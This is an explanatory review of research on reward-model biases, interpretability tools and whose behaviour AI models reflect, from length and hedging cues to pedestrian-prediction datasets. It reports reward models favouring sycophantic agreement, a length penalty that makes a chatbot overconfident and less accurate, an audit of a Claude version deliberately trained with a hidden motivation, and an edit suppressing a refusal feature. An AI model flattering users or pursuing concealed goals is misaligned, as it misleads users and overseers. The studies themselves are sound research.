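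In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one at the top of a leading benchmark. The oldest favoured long answers to maths questions. The newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove this preference, tended to penalise long answers and sometimes scored a long correct answer below a wrong one. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also found that ordinary reward models gave lower scores to longer maths answers.

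Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer also lowered the accuracy of all five models, by an average of 22.6%. The models favoured agreement with the user as well. When Fein and colleagues added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that a model could answer correctly on its own, the model preferred the answer that agreed with the user between 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the model.

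Correcting one cue can make another worse. An overlapping team, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small chatbot with a penalty on length:

score = reward − λ × (length in tokens) / 100

Tokens are words or pieces of words, and λ sets the size of the penalty. When λ is 8, a 12-token expression of doubt lowers the chatbot's score by 0.96 points, so the chatbot scores higher by leaving it out. As λ rose from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the chatbot's stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty caused neither the rise in confidence nor the drop in accuracy, so the penalty was responsible for both.

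Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably tell a real correction from one that moves the problem to another cue, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. Their proof uses the same corrected reward model to train four different starting chatbots. The test scores are identical because the test answers do not come from the chatbots, but training improves one chatbot cleanly and makes others worse. Testers can tell the cases apart by examining each chatbot's answers after training and measuring other cues as well as the corrected one. None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough to establish that a correction had worked.

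Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, try to strengthen the right cue instead of weakening the wrong ones. They train a decoder to recover the intent of a request from the answer alone, and use its errors to steer the reward model towards answers that depend on what the person asked. The decoder chose the shorter and less sycophantic answer 87.7% of the time. It is less clear how well this works against agreement with users in general, because a user's mistaken suggestion is also part of the request.

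### Finding a cue and removing it

Kwon's probes read what a user wanted from a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. Fein and colleagues used a similar method to edit reward models. For doubt, they compared activations h for the same answers with and without a hedging phrase:

p = average h with hedging − average h without it, rescaled to length 1

edited h = h − α (p · h) p

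Here p is the direction that represents hedging, p · h measures how much hedging is present, and α sets how much to remove. Suppose there are only two activations, 3 and 4, and hedging affects only the first. Setting α to 1 changes them to 0 and 4, which removes the hedging signal, while setting it to 1.5 changes them to −1.5 and 4, which reverses the signal.

The edit worked well for hedging. Afterwards, every model preferred direct answers when it could identify the right answer and hedged answers when it could not. A similar edit for length reduced the oldest model's correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07 on a broad set of answers. None of the edits lowered average accuracy on a general benchmark by more than a percentage point. When Lamparth and colleagues later had each reward model pick the best of many answers, the length edit improved the results for four of the five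 models.

Other edits were harder to predict. Fein and colleagues attached the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence to answers and tried to remove the models' general preference for high confidence. In one model, the correlation between the label it preferred and whether the answer was right rose from 0.18 to 0.39. In another, the same edit at the same strength reduced the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, probably because it also removed useful information about how likely the answer was to be right. A weaker edit avoided this loss.

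They could not fix the preference for agreement in this way. Edits that made a model less likely to agree with mistaken users also made it less likely to agree with correct ones, or caused other problems. The activations for the two kinds of agreement seem to overlap too much for a single direction to separate them. Researchers can therefore detect and measure a fault like this without being able to remove it.

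### Features that nobody chose in advance

A probe can detect only features that researchers choose to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* instead learns a long list of features from a network's activations, with only a few active at any time. Researchers work out what each feature means from the text that activates it. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds these features into a reward model, so people can see which ones contributed to a score and adjust their weights. Changing the weights changed the model's preferences, and the model also outperformed conventional reward models. Its design resembles the weighted list of features in early IRL, except that the autoencoder learns the features and people name them afterwards.

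Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes how researchers used such features to explain a chatbot's response to a user's apparent intent. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, correctly answered all 129 two-option questions in a set. When the researchers added a statement that the user meant to use the answer to do harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%. They found that features for detecting harm were interacting with a feature for refusal, which reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%.

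This meets a higher standard than a plausible label, because the researchers used their explanation to predict what an edit would do and were mostly right. They describe the work as preliminary, and it concerns a very simple kind of question. A developer would also not want to keep the edit, since it makes the model help someone who has announced a harmful purpose.

### Turning activations into text

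Reading lists of features takes expertise. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses a language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences. One copy of the model turns an activation into text, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the text alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstructions, so nobody has to supply the correct description. The descriptions can include what the model has inferred about a user, such as their occupation.

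Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of the method on a version of Claude that had deliberately been given a hidden motivation, which led it to do odd things such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An automated auditor had to identify the motivation without seeing the training data behind it. Auditors with the text descriptions succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. This is a large improvement, but they still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The auditors also only had to identify the motivation, not change it.

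The descriptions can be wrong. One included a quote about a white jacket that was nowhere in the conversation. People can catch this kind of error by checking the original text, but claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, which does not guarantee that they are true. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods. Producing the descriptions also takes a lot of compute, because each activation requires hundreds of generated tokens.

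Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining how networks work, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). A complete explanation has proved difficult, but translating network activity into text is proving tractable, and the company now runs monitors based on it. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence. It changed direction partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading what the models write. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar turn to practical problems a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

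In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that networks looked tangled mainly because of fixable problems in early designs and tools, and that researchers can now understand most individual neurons even in very large models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that single neurons could steer a model about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, someone would still have to work out how thousands of them combined to produce one inference about a user.

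### Asking the person

A machine can also state what it has inferred and ask the person whether it is right, which requires no access to the network. The payoffs in Bila and colleagues' building game (10 points for a correct structure, −10 for a wrong one and −5 for a question) show when this is worthwhile. If the model's best guess has a probability p of being right, then:

expected score without asking = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

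expected score after asking = 10 − 5 = 5

If the answer removes all doubt about what the person wants, as in the second line, asking is better whenever p is below 0.75. With the same payoffs, a machine that was 88% sure the walker wanted the café should go ahead without asking.

This policy depends on an accurate estimate of p. The model that left the postbox off its list gave the café a probability of 98%, so a robot using that model would never have asked. A robot that estimates β from a person's corrections has a second warning sign, since a low β suggests that something is missing.

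An answer also covers only what the machine asked about. Huang and colleagues' agents seldom asked about restrictions that users had not stated. The smoker might accept an offer to buy more cigarettes without revealing the wish to quit. A car has no time to question a pedestrian. People who are constantly asked for confirmation may start approving requests without reading them.

Confirming the goal would not have exposed the feeding robot's fault either. The patient would have agreed that the spoon should go to their mouth, and the robot would still have moved it behind their head. Showing the patient or a carer a simulation of the planned movement would have worked much better, and their objection would have supplied the comparison missing from the training data. Tien and colleagues recommend collecting feedback repeatedly in this way, though they explored it only briefly.

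Lamparth and colleagues similarly advise judging a reward model by the behaviour it leads to, not just by its scores on old examples. This requires a simulator or some other safe way to try the behaviour out, and someone who can recognise the fault. Anyone can see a misplaced spoon, but a confident wrong answer to a trivia question looks fine to someone who doesn't know the right one.

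## Whose behaviour the models reflect

A fault that affects only some people is especially hard to notice, because the model will work for testers outside that group. A learned model can pick up such faults at four stages: when researchers record behaviour, when people label it, when a language model is pretrained on text, and when later training turns that model into an assistant. A written model gets them from its authors, who may assume that everyone lives and moves about as they do.

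### Who is in the recordings

*Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (Bokkasam, Gangisetty and colleagues, 2025) presents footage of about 5,000 labelled pedestrians in a crowded urban area in South Asia. It tests eight systems that predict whether someone is about to cross the road, and compares the results with those on JAAD and PIE, two older datasets from streets with more signals and crosswalks. The score is the chance that a system rates a random pedestrian who crosses as more likely to cross than a random one who doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. All eight systems did worse on the new footage than on either older dataset. The best one scored 0.86 on PIE and 0.71 on the new footage, and another fell from 0.86 to 0.61.

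Some of the drop is probably because pedestrians are harder to see in the new scenes, which include night driving, unlike PIE, and traffic that often hides people. Customs also differ. Drivers on the new streets seldom give way, even at crosswalks, so pedestrians set off, pause and change direction to fit into gaps, which researchers call "rolling". In PIE the car usually gives way and the pedestrian carries on. A system that had learned from streets like PIE's that hesitation means "not crossing" would misread people who roll.

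### Who supplies the labels

Reward models are trained on people's comparisons of answers. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) gave seven reward models survey questions to find out whose opinions they match. Elle used the Boltzmann formula to turn each model's scores for the possible answers into percentages that could be compared with the answers of 60 groups of Americans to 493 questions.

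The seven models ranked the groups in similar orders, with an average correlation of 0.67. They were closest to people from the South and people with less formal education, and further from some religious groups and people with more extreme political views. Prompting a model to favour a particular group's views did not correct this. Some models also tended to choose stereotyped answers when the text gave no grounds for them, for example when asked which of two men fleeing an explosion had planted the bomb.

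Elle measured the models, not the labellers, so the results do not show that the labellers held these opinions. A model that gives all answers similar scores would also tend to match whichever group is most evenly divided.

Labels can lose information even when the labellers are a fair sample. SocialGNN learned only from the most common answer for each animation, so if most viewers saw teamwork and others saw a tug-of-war, the label recorded only teamwork.

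### What pretraining adds

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, which has learned from far more text than any set of comparisons contains. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer.

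Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while models built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". On average, five of the ten top-scoring answers from the Gemma group concerned relationships and none concerned achievement. From the Llama group, an average of 3.7 concerned relationships and 2.3 concerned achievement. The original language models already differed in this way before preference training.

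Pretraining therefore acts somewhat like a prior, with the comparisons as evidence. When Christian and colleagues trained new reward models on identical comparisons, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. It took about 100,000 comparisons to remove most of that gap, and even that many did not close the gap between either model and a third, Qwen. Two reward models that other researchers trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still differed strikingly, perhaps because their training method preserves more of the original model. One-word answers are a narrow test, but an assistant with such a leaning could misjudge what matters to someone deciding whether to move away from their family for a better job.

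### What later training removes

Christian and colleagues also give the formula for how training on a reward changes a language model:

P(answer) ∝ P(answer before training) × exp(k × reward)

Here k sets how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose 60% of labellers think that people who share a birdhouse they have made want praise, and 40% think they want advice. A reward model that fits these labels scores praise higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the language model was equally likely to give praise or advice before training, it will give praise 60% of the time when k is 1, 88% when k is 5 and 98% when k is 10. Strong training can therefore almost eliminate the minority's answer even when the labels are accurate.

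In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) measured the overall effect of post-training on predictions of human behaviour, using Psych-201, a dataset of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. In three families of open models, versions trained further as assistants, for reasoning or to handle images nearly always predicted people less well than their base models. The average losses were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for assistants, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models that handle images. But for Qwen assistants, the loss grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. The trained models' most likely answers also matched people's choices less well than the base models' did, so less random answers were not the only cause of the losses.

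Later training makes predictions of human behaviour worse in some situations and better in others. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and further-trained models. In repeated games such as bargaining, where people remember how the other player has treated them, the base model predicted people better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In games played only once, the further-trained model was the better predictor about four times as often as the base model. People's choices in those games also correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, game theory's prediction for players who each respond optimally to the other. The researchers suggest that later training moves predictions towards how people are supposed to act. If so, it brings back something like the rationality assumption that experts write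 into their models.

The effect of training a model as an assistant also depends on how much people agree. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models could predict the spread of people's answers in 20 datasets. Assistant training improved predictions by up to 40 points out of 100 when nearly everyone agreed, but made them worse on the most divided questions. The effect changed from positive to negative at about the level of disagreement in a 75–25 split between two options. The comparison is not perfectly even, because the researchers asked the trained models to state percentages but read the base models' percentages from their internal probabilities.

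### People who look too much alike

In *BehaviorBench*, Huang and colleagues compared the spread of models' answers with the spread of people's answers on nine tasks involving economic games and personality questionnaires.

| Model | Spread, as a share of people's | Rank for predicting individuals | Rank for matching the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53% | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 2 | 1 |
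| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 4 | 11 |
| Centaur | 93% | 18 | 2 |

When a model's answers vary too little, unusual people look almost impossible. If people's answers follow a bell curve, about one person in 44 is at least two standard deviations above the average. In a model with the right average but only 53% of the spread, about one in 12,000 would be that far above the average. An assistant that used this model as its prior would need very strong evidence before it concluded that someone wanted something unusual.

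The loss can be extreme. In one of the games, a player chooses how many of 100 boxes to open, earning a point for each, but gets nothing if one of them contains a bomb. Opening 50 gives the highest average score. People choose many different numbers, but 11 of the 14 general-purpose models had exactly the same error, 17.7 on a 100-point scale, compared with 5.6 for Centaur. Those 11 models probably all gave the same answer nearly every time.

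The models can often estimate how people's choices vary more accurately than they can reproduce that variation. When Huang and colleagues asked for the percentage of people who would make each choice, instead of repeatedly asking a model to play as a person, Claude Opus 5's average error across the games fell from 26.7 to 8.9 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 21.3 to 5.4, though Centaur's rose from 16.9 to 32.3. A designer who wants a prior over people's goals should therefore ask a language model how common each goal is, rather than what a typical person would want.

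*BehaviorBench* includes people from many countries but does not break down its results by country or group. *SimBench* compares groups, using models from 2025 or earlier. The five best models scored lower when predicting one group's answers than when predicting the whole population's. The average drop was 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they were, 5.0 for political groups and 1.2 for men or women. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differed most, so the usual drop is probably smaller.

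### The designer as the sample

Expert-built models can also depend on a narrow group of people. The expert models compared with Centaur used parameters estimated from the same, mostly Western, participants. Suppose researchers estimate a β of 1 from people who know a town well, but visitors wander more and have a β of 0.5. When a visitor takes two steps towards the café, the model will assign a 98% probability to the café being their goal, when the correct probability is 88%.

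A list of goals reflects the life of whoever wrote it. A designer who drives everywhere may leave out the bus stop, and the model will then make mistakes about people who take the bus. The choice of features can cause the same problem. If a wheelchair user takes a longer route through a park to avoid steps, a model that includes distance and scenery but not steps will attribute the choice to a preference for scenery.

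The rolling pedestrians show how a rationality assumption can turn a custom into a preference. Suppose a car approaches someone standing at the kerb, and a written model has to judge whether they want to cross. For someone who does, stepping out is worth 2 if the driver gives way and −10 if they have to jump back, while waiting is worth 0. The designer comes from a city where drivers give way 95% of the time, so the model uses:

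value of stepping out = 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 10 = 1.4

With β = 1, the Boltzmann formula gives someone who wants to cross only a 20% chance of waiting. Someone who is just meeting a friend there will certainly wait. If the two goals start out equally likely, the probability that the person wants to cross falls to 17% after they wait for one car and to 4% after they wait for a second.

On a street where drivers give way only 10% of the time, stepping out is worth −8.8. Nearly everyone who wants to cross will wait, so waiting reveals almost nothing, and the probability that the person wants to cross should stay at about 50% however many cars pass. The designer's model wrongly treats this caution as a lack of interest in crossing, so its probability falls with each car. A check for unexplained behaviour would not catch the error, because the model predicts that someone who doesn't want to cross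 will wait. The car may then fail to slow down for a person who is about to step into a gap.

### Which kind of bias is easier to correct

Defenders of written models reply that the models' assumptions are visible. Anyone who knows the street can point out that the 95% is wrong, and changing that number corrects the inference. Pereira's tests with incomplete domain theories support part of this reply, but they relied on someone knowing which parts were doubtful. The people whose intent a model gets wrong seldom review it, so an assumption that all the reviewers share can go unchallenged for years even though it is visible.

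Defenders of learned models reply that developers can retrain them on wider data, and more direct evidence supports this. Binz and colleagues found that training on human choices improved Centaur's predictions on new tasks by 0.28 standard deviations. This gain is larger than the loss that later training usually causes. When Huang and colleagues trained two general-purpose models on a broad mixture of behavioural data, the models' errors in matching the population fell by 46% to 63%. The data have to be different as well as plentiful, since Oh and Gobet concluded that more participants of the same kind would add little.

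None of these studies tested whether adding a missing group to the training data corrects the model's mistakes about that group. One could test this directly by training the same pedestrian predictor with and without footage of streets where people roll rather than walk, then comparing the two versions' errors on those streets.

The evidence only partly supports the claim that learned models can be fitted to individuals. Binz and colleagues gave models each participant's age, gender, nationality, education and any diagnosis, where available, but this made almost no difference to the predictions. Huang and colleagues' extra training improved predictions of individuals by only 4% to 12%. A person's own behaviour is much more useful. On personality questions with five possible answers, the best model was right 32% of the time when given only the person's demographics, and 49% when given their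 answers to related questions. Fitting a model to someone therefore requires a record of their past behaviour, which a car does not have for a pedestrian it has not encountered before.

In an unfamiliar place, an expert-built model may be easier to correct than a learned one, because it can be updated with a locally measured number. If observers watched 100 drivers approach waiting pedestrians and ten gave way, they could estimate the local rate at 10%, give or take about six percentage points. That is far less data than a neural network needs, but someone must first suspect that the local rate differs from the rate where the model was built.
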